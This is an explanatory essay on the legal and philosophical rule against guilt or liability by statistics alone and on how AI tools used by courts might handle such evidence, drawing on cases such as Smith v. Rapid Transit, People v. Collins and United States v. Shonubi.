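# Do AI systems that assist courts respect the rule against guilt by statistics alone?

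## What is purely statistical evidence, and where does AI meet it?

Purely statistical evidence is a frequency in a group the defendant belongs to, offered as the only proof against them. Courts often refuse to find anyone guilty or liable on such evidence, even when the frequency is very high. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about that refusal since the 1970s, mostly with human judges and jurors in mind. Judges have begun to use AI systems to summarise files, build chronologies and draft judgments, so it matters whether those systems handle such evidence as a court would.

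Two invented cases are central to the debate. In the prison yard case, which the legal scholar Charles Nesson put forward in 1979, 100 prisoners are exercising when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard, while one takes no part. *Probability of Guilt* (Günther, 2025) adds a video that shows 99 attackers and one man standing alone in a corner, but is too unclear to identify anybody. Prosecutors pick one of the 100 at random and put him on trial with no other evidence. The probability that he is guilty is 99%, yet many people who think about the case feel that a court should not convict him.

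The blue bus is a civil case. A bus runs down Mrs Brown in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses and Red Bus owns the rest. She is the only witness, and she is colour-blind. She sues Blue Bus and offers the 80% figure as her proof that the bus was theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) takes this version from a 1971 article by the law professor Laurence Tribe. The example is based on a real lawsuit, Smith v. Rapid Transit. Here too the common reaction is that she should lose, although 80% is well over half.

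These cases are puzzling because a small change reverses people's reaction. Günther replaces the video with an eyewitness who testifies that she saw this prisoner kill the guard. She is very reliable but not perfectly so, and her testimony brings the probability of guilt to the same 99%. Many people think that is enough to convict.

Real cases will rarely have as little evidence as either story, so "only proof" needs a precise definition. Ross (2020), in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, counts a case as resting on purely statistical evidence when statistics are the only support for one of the claims a party must establish to win. In an injury suit, for instance, those claims are that the claimant suffered harm, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant was negligent. Mrs Brown could have X-rays, a police report and proof that the driver was speeding, and her case against Blue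 Bus would still be purely statistical on whose bus it was. The objection concerns whether the evidence is enough for a verdict, which is a separate question from whether a court should hear it. A judge could admit the fleet share into evidence and still hold that it does not prove the claim.

### Standards of proof and the threshold view

A standard of proof sets how strong a case must be for a verdict. Most civil cases use preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. This difference can change the outcome. A criminal court acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but the victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the same killing.

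Courts have mostly described these standards in words. American judges have equated proof beyond reasonable doubt with "moral certainty" and with an "abiding conviction", and some have said that trying to define it only makes it less clear. The probability threshold view instead holds that a standard of proof is met whenever the probability of guilt or liability exceeds a fixed number, which is 0.5 for preponderance and around 0.9 or 0.95 for a criminal conviction.

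The numbers need not be arbitrary. One derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, starts from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A conviction makes sense when the expected cost of convicting an innocent person is lower than the expected cost of acquitting a guilty one, and that holds when

probability of guilt ÷ probability of innocence > cost of a false conviction ÷ cost of a false acquittal

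If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, conviction requires the odds of guilt to exceed 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9. In a civil case, where a mistake against either side might do equal harm, the threshold falls to 0.5.

On the threshold view, the probability alone settles both cases: 99% is enough to convict the randomly chosen prisoner, and 80% is enough to hold Blue Bus liable. Most people are reluctant to accept this, and Ross gives good reasons to think that reasonable doubt doesn't explain their reluctance. Courts regularly convict on evidence that nobody would rate as 99% reliable on reflection. The discomfort also remains if 9,999 of 10,000 prisoners took part in the attack, which reduces the chance of error to one in ten thousand.

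Purely statistical evidence is usually contrasted with individualized evidence, which bears on what this defendant did, such as testimony, a fingerprint or a camera recording. Individualized evidence has proved difficult to define more precisely, and several theories compete, partly because all evidence relies on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people who saw something at that distance, in that light, tend to be right about it, and that is a claim about a group of witnesses. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) accepts this point and offers a weaker definition. Evidence is case-specific if it helps to tie the defendant to a particular crime, with its own date and location, even if it does not single out one person. For example, a sighting of a young man near the scene at the relevant hour qualifies.

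Di Bello and colleagues built that definition to exclude profile evidence, meaning lasting traits, such as a prior record, that are more common among offenders. It is less clear whether the definition also excludes the prison yard evidence, since the defendant's presence in that yard at that hour is highly specific in time and place. They distinguish the yard from profile evidence because being there has only an incidental connection with the killing, whereas people suppose that a burglary record has a real connection with burglary. The two kinds of evidence raise different worries, and a system that handles one well could handle the other badly.

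A base rate is how common a property is in a population before anything is known about the particular case, such as the 80% of buses that are blue. The reference class is the group whose frequency is used as the individual's probability, and there is usually more than one to choose from. If 3% of smokers have lung cancer and 0.1% of people who exercise regularly have it, neither figure gives the risk for a smoker who exercises. A third standard case, the gatecrasher, has the same problem. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid, so any spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying. That figure treats all the spectators as the reference class. Using people with a history of trespassing, or people without one, might give a very different figure for a particular spectator.

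Even the blue bus example has versions that differ on which buses are counted. The encyclopedia's figure is 80% of the buses in the town, while Ross's is 75% of the buses on the route where the accident happened.

### One bus, two kinds of 80%

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1:

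posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 give a probability of 4/5, or 0.8.

Blue Bus owns 80 buses for every 20 that Red Bus owns. Based on fleet share alone, the odds that a blue bus hit Mrs Brown are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

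Now suppose that, instead of the fleet share, the evidence is a passer-by who says that the bus was blue. Tests show that she names the colour of a bus correctly 80% of the time, whichever colour it is. If the bus was blue, the chance that she says "blue" is 0.8; if it was red, the chance is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. With even prior odds, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, and the probability that the bus was blue is again 0.8.

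The fleet share gives prior odds of 4 to 1 that the bus was blue, and the testimony multiplies them by 4. The combined odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such accidents, blue buses cause 80 and red buses 20. The witness correctly says "blue" in 64 of the 80 and wrongly says "blue" in 4 of the 20, so she is right in 64 of the 68 cases where she says "blue". If she had said "red", the odds would be even, because she says "red" in 16 of the blue-bus cases and 16 of the red-bus cases.

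The same 80% can be used in two ways. In the combined case, the base rate is a starting point, which is then adjusted by evidence that depends on this particular bus. In Mrs Brown's lawsuit, the base rate is the whole proof, and this is the use that courts reject. The first use is ordinary good reasoning, and leaving the base rate out is a well-known error called the base rate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an expert testifies that a suspect's blood matches a stain, and that 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence. If the other evidence made the suspect only 1% likely to be the source before the test, the match raises that to about 17%, not to the 95% that people might infer from the 5% coincidence rate.

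Skill with base rates is therefore weak evidence that a system used for fact-finding (deciding what happened, as opposed to what the law is) respects the rule against proof by statistics alone. A system that ignored base rates would never break the rule, but it would reason poorly, telling a court that a 17% probability was 95%. A system trained to excel at Bayesian reasoning might get every probability right and still find against Blue Bus on its fleet share alone.

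The line between the two uses is less sharp than the arithmetic suggests. If the standard of proof were 0.9, the witness alone, at 0.8, would fall short. Adding the fleet share raises the probability to 0.94, which meets the standard, so a base rate used only as a starting point has still decided the outcome. This may not trouble anyone in a case about buses. But when the starting point is how often people of the defendant's neighbourhood or ethnic group commit crimes, innocent members of that group run a higher risk of conviction on the same evidence. This is one reason some scholars would keep such priors out of criminal trials.

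The fleet share also may not yield 0.8. It does if every bus in town was equally likely to have caused the accident, but the story does not say so. The draft paper *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* illustrates this with a scribbled-on library book. Annie owns 80 pens and Bob owns 20, and one of them defaced the book. Nobody would put the odds at 4 to 1 that Annie did it, because the culprit first decided to scribble and only then reached for a pen. The same can be true of a bus accident if its real cause was something the company did.

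In the draft's most striking variant, exactly one of the two companies has a reckless policy that gives each of its buses a 5% chance of crashing, and exactly one bus has crashed. A fleet of 80 buses under this policy would usually have more than one crash, so the probability of exactly one is only about 0.07. For a fleet of 20, it is about 0.38. If each company was equally likely to have the policy, the probability that Blue Bus was responsible is roughly 16%. Someone who refuses to hold Blue Bus liable may therefore be rejecting statistical proof, or may doubt that the probability is 0.8. This doubt does not arise in the prison yard case, because the prosecutors' random choice guarantees the 99% probability.

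### What courts use AI for

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train it to follow instructions, so that a user can give it a bundle of witness statements and ask for a summary. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) classes such systems as generative AI and distinguishes them from predictive AI, an older family that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to forecast new ones. A tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend is predictive AI. Any statistics behind a language model's prose are much harder to see than those in such a tool's output, which is openly statistical.

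In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits judges to a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports but does not replace judicial decisions. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that pilots have covered summarising, transcription, redaction, building chronologies and analysing documents. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the United Kingdom and have web access switched off.

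The statement also bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, according to *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026). The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains accountable for it.

Analysing documents is close to assessing evidence, though. Whoever builds a chronology decides which events belong in it, and a two-page summary of forty pages of testimony leaves most of it out. The permitted uses also seem to be widening. The law firm Wiggin, in *AI and the Judiciary*, describes guidance to judges that recommended AI for summaries and administrative work and warned against it for legal research or analysis. Scottish Legal News reports in *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up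 Crown Court cases* that the Ministry of Justice now plans to test AI that will analyse case material and carry out legal research in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases.

Other countries have gone further. Ferrari and colleagues compare Brazil, China and the United States. Brazil has one of the highest litigation rates in the world, and its courts are building their own generative systems for core judicial work. Brazil's rules sort uses by risk and forbid some, including predicting reoffending from personality traits. Ferrari is a federal judge in Brazil and sat on the working group for the country's rules on generative AI, so this is partly an insider's account. In China, a national system finds and analyses similar past cases and drafts judgments, while some regions offer "robojudges" and self-service mediation, in which software helps the parties settle. American courts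 have been warier, after bad experiences with risk assessment tools and with invented citations in lawyers' filings, and have a patchwork of local pilots.

Some judges already use unofficial AI tools. Mawson (2026) reports in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that a South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile a set of car payments. Working out who paid what is plainly fact-finding. The country's draft policy on AI was still unfinished in October 2026, although a judges' conference in July had resolved that human oversight and judicial decision-making must stay central. In Canada, the national judicial council issued updated guidelines the same month, and several Quebec courts had published their own shortly before, as Salyzyn (2026) notes in *Summarize This?*. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, find the tools available to judges unsatisfactory and propose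 a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models.

### How statistics enter a machine-assisted decision

Statistics can reach a verdict through an AI system by three routes, and the official safeguards do not cover them equally well.

Statistical evidence reaches an AI system most plainly through the case file. Mrs Brown's lawyers submit a table of fleet shares, and a court clerk asks a language model for a memo on whether Blue Bus is liable. The model might apply the threshold view and recommend a verdict for Mrs Brown because 80% is more than half. Or it might write that nothing in the file apart from the fleet share connects Blue Bus with the accident. In both cases the figure is visible, so Blue Bus can dispute it or argue for a different reference class, and a judge who reads the memo can see what it rests on. Human review has a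 fair chance of working here if the judge knows the rule and checks whether the memo relies on statistics alone.

Sometimes the file contains no statistics and the model supplies them from background knowledge. Suppose the accident happened in a named city, and the model's training text included the fact that one operator runs most of the buses there. Or suppose a burglary file mentions the defendant's old conviction for an unrelated purpose. The model's background knowledge about bus companies or burglars could bias its reading of an unclear witness statement, even though no number is written down. The parties can't challenge the figure because neither of them offered it.

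Background knowledge is not improper in itself. Human fact-finders rely on common sense and experience, and a model without any could not make sense of a witness statement. The danger is that an unstated frequency about a group takes the place of proof. On the source of the problem, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Judicial Guidance* (2025), notes that the new version of the guidance for English judges expands on the risk of bias in training data. Checking the output is harder. A judge can catch an invented or missing fact by comparing a summary with the file, but that check would not catch a summary in which every sentence is accurate and a base rate has determined what to stress and what to leave out.

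Finally, someone may treat the model's output itself as proof. For example, a system reads the file and reports with 90% confidence that Blue Bus is liable, and the judge counts that as a reason to find it liable. If the 90% means anything, it probably means that the system was right in nine out of ten past cases. The judge is then inferring that this verdict is probably correct because most of the system's verdicts are. That inference uncomfortably resembles Mrs Brown's, but it also resembles relying on the passer-by with her 80% record, whom any court would hear.

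Courts already tolerate openly statistical outputs when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Di Bello and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the judge is then asking about any future offence, rather than about one particular past act, as in a verdict on liability. The English position statement bars AI from determining an outcome or displacing the assessment of evidence, which on paper keeps such statistics from deciding verdicts. They can enter more easily where software drafts judgments from similar past cases, as in China. How similar cases usually ended is a frequency in a group, and a draft can present it to the judge worded as a finding about this defendant.

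## When do courts accept or refuse proof by statistics alone?

Courts developed the rule against proof by statistics alone case by case, and the decisions usually cited for it are narrower than the textbook examples. In other cases, courts have accepted statistics as sufficient proof for a verdict. Some scholars conclude that no such rule exists.

### Two Massachusetts cases

The most quoted wording on this question comes from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co* (1940), an insurance case that involved no statistics. In 1934 Upham Sargent set out to kayak down the Nottaway River in northern Quebec, which has a long series of dangerous rapids. He was never seen again, but local people found his paddle beside a whirlpool and part of the kayak under some rocks. His insurance policy paid out if an accident was the sole cause of his death. A geologist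 testified that one man in a loaded kayak could not get down the river without drowning, but conceded that Sargent might have reached the bank and starved. The trial judge ordered a verdict for the insurer. The higher court reversed that decision, and the claimant won.

In explaining the preponderance of the evidence standard, the court wrote that a party does not prove a claim merely by showing that "mathematically the chances somewhat favor" it. For example, the fact that coloured cars outnumber black ones among this year's models does not prove that an undescribed new car is coloured. Nor can a court find that a particular man did not die of cancer just because most men don't. The evidence has to produce "actual belief" in the mind of the judge or jury, even if some doubt remains. These remarks did not decide the case, since the claimant had enough evidence anyway. The word "somewhat"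 also leaves it unclear how the court would have treated a 99% chance.

Five years later the same judges relied on that passage in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case on which the blue bus example is based. At about one in the morning, a woman driving along Main Street in Winthrop swerved to avoid an oncoming bus and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit held the only franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable showed a bus leaving one end of the route at 12:45 for a half-hour trip. The court held that it was conjecture to conclude from this that the bus was Rapid Transit's, because a private or chartered bus could have been using the street.

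The textbook version changes nearly all of this. It adds the blue bus, the rival company on Main Street and the fleet share. The real plaintiff's evidence was better than Mrs Brown's in one respect, since the timetable put one of the defendant's buses near the right place at about the right time. But it was also worse, because nobody knew how many other buses used the street at night. *Smith* is therefore good authority against guessing from a likelihood that nobody has measured, but weaker authority against relying on a measured 80%.

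A closer match is *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber Company*, a federal appeal from 1969. A tyre exploded and injured a mechanic at a store that got 75 to 80% of such tyres from the defendant. The court would not let a jury find from that share alone that the defendant made the tyre.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court continued to apply its rule after *Smith*. In *Tartas's Case*, a 1952 compensation claim over a worker who caught anthrax, the court repeated that favourable mathematical chances are not enough. In a later claim over a cancer death, it applied the same passage to a doctor's opinion, which it thought expressed only "a mathematical likelihood" that an accident at work had contributed.

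### Odds of one in 12 million

The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) is the standard warning about statistical evidence in criminal trials. Someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blonde ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted that description, but the identifications were weak. So the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor and had him assume a frequency for each feature, such as one in ten cars being partly yellow and one in four men having a moustache. Multiplying the six frequencies gave a chance of one in 12 million that a random couple would have all six features. The prosecutor treated this as the chance that the Collinses were innocent.

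The court reversed Malcolm's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures. Multiplying them is correct only if the features are independent, but men with beards often have moustaches too. Even a correct result would have shown only how rare such couples are, not which of them committed the robbery.

An appendix to the judgment works out how likely it is that another couple fitted the description. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been in the area, so that the expected number of matching couples is one. The chance of at least one match is then about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of two or more is about 1 − 2/e, or 26%. Given that one matching couple exists, the chance of another is

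(1 − 2/e) ÷ (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.42

This is the "over 40 percent" figure in the judgment. It depends heavily on the assumed number of couples, falling to about 4% with one million instead of 12 million. Even so, a rare description does not identify anyone until somebody estimates how many people it could fit.

An eyewitness in *Collins* had identified Malcolm as the driver, so the evidence was not purely statistical. The judges wrote that they intended "no general disapproval" of mathematics as an aid to fact-finding. They objected to invented figures and to a jury being overly impressed by them.

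### Specific evidence

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, made the clearest demand for evidence other than statistics in *United States v. Shonubi* (1997). In December 1991 customs officers at JFK airport detained Charles Shonubi on his arrival from Nigeria, and he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him of importing it. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, and sentenced him to 151 months for a total of 3,419.2 grams. The appeals court set that sentence aside in 1993 and required "specific evidence" of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

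Judge Weinstein then held an elaborate hearing, with data on 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at the same airport over the same period. A government expert had a computer add up seven of their loads, drawn at random, and repeat this 100,000 times. He estimated a 75% probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on his seven earlier trips. Weinstein settled on a total of between one and three kilograms and again imposed 151 months. The Second Circuit rejected the sentence again because it required evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and the records covered only other couriers. In *United States v. Shonubi*, the Eastern District of New York finally sentenced him to 97 months, based only on the heroin he had carried on the night of his arrest.

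Specific evidence can be circumstantial. The appeals court listed records such as a drug dealer's ledger, which are circumstantial evidence, among the things that would have been enough. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) stresses the distinction between specific and direct evidence, which Weinstein had missed. English courts will convict of murder on circumstantial evidence alone, and nobody thinks this conflicts with requiring evidence about the defendant.

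Evidence can concern the defendant and still not be specific. Weinstein's first calculation used only Shonubi's own final load, and it also failed, because the weight he carried on one trip did not establish what he carried on the others. The court did accept an estimate for that final trip, which a chemist made by weighing the heroin in four of the 103 balloons and multiplying up. Shonubi had not objected to the estimate, and it relied on a sample of the heroin in dispute, not on a frequency taken from other events.

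The decision has limits. The court said it demanded better evidence because federal sentencing rules punished uncharged drug dealing as severely as if a jury had convicted the defendant of it. It also allowed that data about other couriers might help once some specific evidence was available.

### Verdicts that rest on statistics

A cold hit is a match that police find by running DNA from a crime scene through a database. In a pure cold hit, the match is the only evidence against the defendant. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss, 2020) cites a survey in which the law professor Andrea Roth found that American appeals courts had uniformly rejected the argument that a cold hit merely puts the defendant in a class of suspects. Maryland's highest court upheld a conviction on DNA testimony in 2013, and Ireland's Supreme Court upheld one in 2017 where DNA was the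 only evidence of identity. In England, according to Kotsoglou, the Court of Appeal first treated DNA alone as insufficient, but later held that no principle stops a jury from considering a case that depends solely on the defendant's DNA on an article left at the scene.

The arithmetic of *Collins* helps to explain the difference. If one unrelated person in a trillion has a given DNA profile, the expected number of other matching people in a world of eight billion is 0.008. A second match is therefore very unlikely, whereas the California court was troubled by the chance of a second matching couple. A DNA match also starts from a trace that somebody left at the scene, while a fleet share would be the same if the accident had never happened. In *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, Di Bello thinks that the important question is whether the evidence is as specific as the accusation,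 and that statistics can pass or fail this test like any other evidence.

Even a match that is not in doubt may not be enough to prove guilt. In a 2010 American case, investigators found a drop of a murdered woman's blood on her former partner's shoe. The court held the evidence insufficient to prove that the partner had killed her, because the two had lived together for a long time and the blood could have got there innocently.

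DNA may be a special case, but *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes* (Allen and Smiciklas, 2022) collects examples that are harder to treat as exceptions. To prove mail fraud, prosecutors must show that someone used the mail. Several federal appeals courts have let them do this by showing that an office normally posts letters of that kind, and one upheld a conviction even though the witness conceded that staff might not always have followed the practice. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court let jurors infer that a defendant's heroin was smuggled because the vast majority of heroin in the country was. By Ross's definition, these are cases of purely statistical evidence, since a frequency is the only support for something the prosecution had to prove. They are probably the best evidence against a general rule. However, the courts used the frequencies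 only to decide how a letter or a drug had travelled, not whether the defendant was the person who had posted the false claim or possessed the heroin.

Injuries from drugs and chemicals raise the problem in civil law, because a disease seldom shows what caused it. In 1995 a federal appeals court considered claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. It held that studies of groups could prove causation by a preponderance only if they showed a relative risk above two, meaning that exposed children had more than twice the usual rate of defects. The reason is that, on simple assumptions, the share of exposed cases that the drug caused is

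1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

which exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds two. This is the threshold view from the previous section, applied by a court to a group frequency. The families' experts had not shown a risk that high. Judge Weinstein had reasoned in a similar spirit in 1984, in litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange. He warned that if courts insist on particular proof where it can hardly ever exist, companies that have almost certainly injured thousands of people may escape liability. He was assessing a settlement, so no verdict depended on the point.

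Courts in California and New York went further for a drug that many companies had made to the same formula. Injured people could not show whose pills their mothers had taken, so in *Sindell* (1980) and *Hymowitz* (1989) the courts made manufacturers liable in proportion to their share of the market. This changes what the claimant has to prove, although it is often cited as a verdict by statistics. A manufacturer with 80% of the market pays 80% of the damages without any finding that it made the particular pill, whereas under ordinary rules a finding that Blue Bus probably caused the accident would make it pay all of Mrs Brown's damages.

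Statistics are the natural proof when the claim is about a pattern. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that they are competent evidence of employment discrimination, although the employer can rebut them. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court let workers at a meat plant use average times to show how much unpaid time they had spent putting on and taking off protective gear.

California has extended the use of statistical proof to criminal justice. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes how the state's Racial Justice Act of 2020 departs from *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court required proof of intentional bias in the defendant's own case. Under the Act, defendants can use statistics to show that prosecutors in their county charged them more severely than people in a similar situation, or that courts there sentenced them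 more severely. The Act therefore uses group statistics to protect defendants from the state rather than to prove their guilt. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had reached the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing. Two of the claims failed because the judges rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for giving no examples of people who had been treated differently for similar conduct. Some judges therefore still look for individual cases even when a statute allows statistical proof.

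### Is there a rule at all?

Allen and Smiciklas argue that American law has no general aversion to statistics. In their view, courts ask whether evidence is reliable, and reliable statistics can be admitted and can support a verdict alone. The plaintiff in *Smith* lost because the evidence was poor, and hardly any later court has treated the case as important. Courts in other states have cited *Collins* 79 times, almost always on the need for sound data and careful presentation. The Massachusetts court itself said in 1988 that courts had been reluctant mainly where figures were speculative or misleading. In 2014 it called fingerprint evidence "necessarily probabilistic" and still held it sufficient for a conviction.

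This is a useful correction to the philosophical literature, which has often treated a few old cases as the prevailing law. But "reliable" can mean two things. An 80% fleet share may be an accurate count of buses and still be a poor guide to which bus hit Mrs Brown. If reliability only requires an accurate count, then *Guenther* counts against Allen and Smiciklas's view. They reply that few courts have followed it. Among the later decisions citing it, they found only one that suggested any resistance to probability. If reliability also requires a good connection between the figure and the event, their test might exclude the same evidence as the traditional rule, for a different reason.

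Krauss goes further and tries to show that statistics *should* be enough. He starts from the presumption that a court should give all relevant evidence the weight it deserves. Refusing to act on accurate statistics harms victims and injured claimants. Krauss thinks philosophers have identified real differences between statistics and testimony but haven't shown why those differences should matter in a trial, whose main purpose is to find out what happened.

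Krauss takes one fairness problem seriously. In the gatecrasher case, 501 of the 1,000 spectators owe the rodeo a dollar each. If 50.1% is enough against one spectator, it is enough against all 1,000, and the organisers could collect $1,000 when they are owed $501. One of his replies is that each spectator might pay about 50 cents, as in market-share liability. That would cap the total at about $501, but the 499 people who bought tickets would still have to pay again. Krauss also accepts that courts may well reject the evidence in the textbook cases, but he objects to generalising from those cases to all statistical evidence.

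Kotsoglou reads the case law the other way, and sees signs of a "specific evidence rule" that higher courts in several countries apply without having stated it clearly. Some of his support is weak. He quotes the US Supreme Court's remark in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that certain evidence was "worlds away" from significant proof. The Court was deciding whether about 1.5 million women could sue together, and the remark was about the testimony of a sociologist who could not say how many of the company's decisions had been affected by stereotypes.

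In his better example, from Germany, the Federal Labour Court held that a computer simulation based on workforce statistics was not conclusive for the individual case. German civil procedure also requires the judge to be convinced that an allegation is true. In a 1970 case about a woman who claimed to be the Tsar's daughter Anastasia, the Federal Court of Justice described the necessary conviction as a practical degree of certainty that silences doubt without excluding it entirely. A high probability is therefore not enough if the judge remains unconvinced. This standard is close to the "actual belief" of *Sargent*, and neither settles whether statistics could ever properly convince a judge.

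The sharpest factual disagreement is about *Shonubi*. Allen and Smiciklas regard it as an interpretation of the sentencing rules, one they say the Second Circuit disavowed in 2008 when it called the earlier discussion of specific evidence "merely dictum". The 2008 decision let a judge use the market price of drugs to estimate a quantity from a defendant's drug money. Money seized from the defendant is evidence of his own dealing, so the result is easy to reconcile with *Shonubi*.

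The requirement of specific evidence has also survived, at least for drug quantities in the Second Circuit. That court's *U.S.A v. Danzi* (2011) adopted *Shonubi*'s definition of specific evidence. In *United States v. Pauling* (2019), a jury had found that a conspiracy involved at least 100 grams of heroin. The government had proved 89, and the court held that the evidence could not support the other 11. It cited *Shonubi* for the point that without specific evidence a jury's finding on quantity is only "surmise and conjecture". *Pauling* concerned a jury's verdict at trial, so the old sentencing rules can't fully explain the requirement. In another appeal, by a defendant named Zayas, the court noted its earlier disapproval of extrapolating drug quantities but did not need to decide the point.

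### What the EU AI Act adds

A ban in the European Union's AI Act looks like a statutory version of the rule. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Recital 42, in the Act's explanatory preamble, links this ban to the presumption of innocence. It says people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", and lists nationality, place of residence, number of children and type of car among the traits that cannot be the sole basis for a prediction.

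The ban probably does not reach ordinary fact-finding at trial. It covers risk assessments of people, mainly forecasts that someone will offend. The recital mentions an "actual" offence as well as a potential one, so the ban might also cover a tool that inferred a past crime from traits alone. But the Article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A model that summarises the evidence against a defendant would therefore normally fall outside the ban. The ban does not protect Blue Bus either, because it is a company in a civil suit. The prison yard case is less clear, but a man's presence in the yard has little to do with his personality.

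A separate part of the Act treats AI as high-risk when it helps judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. This category excludes purely administrative tools. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and design for human oversight, and courts that use them have duties too. None of these duties specifies how much evidence a verdict needs.

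The ban on profiling has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For AI systems that assist courts, the duties would then apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. That change may have taken effect since.

### A norm narrow enough to be true

The decisions support roughly this rule: *a court should not find that a particular defendant did a particular past act when the only evidence connecting the defendant with that act is a frequency in a group the defendant belongs to.* The rule is a generalisation from cases, and it is firmer in some places than others. The Massachusetts courts and the Second Circuit come closest to stating it, though in different terms and for different kinds of dispute. A court that accepted Krauss's argument could depart from it.

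The norm allows a court to hear a base rate or combine it with other evidence. Whether a DNA match alone can support a conviction depends on the jurisdiction. The norm does not apply where the claim is about a pattern, or where the law makes defendants liable for their share of a risk. A model would break the norm if it recommended a verdict against Blue Bus on the fleet share alone. It would also make a legal mistake if it dismissed a pay discrimination claim because the proof was "only statistics", or if it treated a DNA match as if it could never support a conviction by itself in an American court.

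## Why might a highly probable verdict still lack proof?

The risk of error can't fully explain a refusal to convict the prisoner on a 99% frequency, because relying on the eyewitness in the first section carries the same risk. Since at least the 1980s, philosophers have looked for what else proof requires.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, divide the possible answers into two kinds. On an epistemic answer, statistics are a worse ground for believing that someone is guilty. On a practical answer, the law has its own reasons for treating statistics differently, such as the incentives that verdicts create. They think a practical answer can't be the full explanation, because people are also reluctant to rely on statistics outside the law. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets, and the draw has taken place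 but you haven't heard the result. Most people would deny that you *know* your ticket lost. Now suppose your ticket had one chance in a thousand, and the newspaper prints winning numbers that aren't yours. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you won is again one in a million, but most people would say you now know you lost.

### A causal link to the crime

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that people feel such cases lack evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact. In her main example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs and Green Cab runs the rest. The connection can take several forms. The cab could have looked red to a witness because it was red. A drunken brawl at a party for Red Cab's drivers could help explain why one of them caused the accident. Or the evidence and the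 accident could have a common cause, for instance if a red cab with a visibly drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on. Red Cab's share of the cabs has no such connection with the accident.

Thomson does not object to statistical evidence as such. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so she counts the figures as individualized evidence.

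In the prison yard case, if the defendant attacked the guard, his guilt helped cause the footage, because the camera filmed his attack. But Thomson also requires that some feature distinguishing the defendant from the other candidates helped produce the evidence. Nothing in the blurred footage depends on which of the 100 men stood in the corner. An eyewitness's testimony meets the requirement if she named the defendant because she saw his face.

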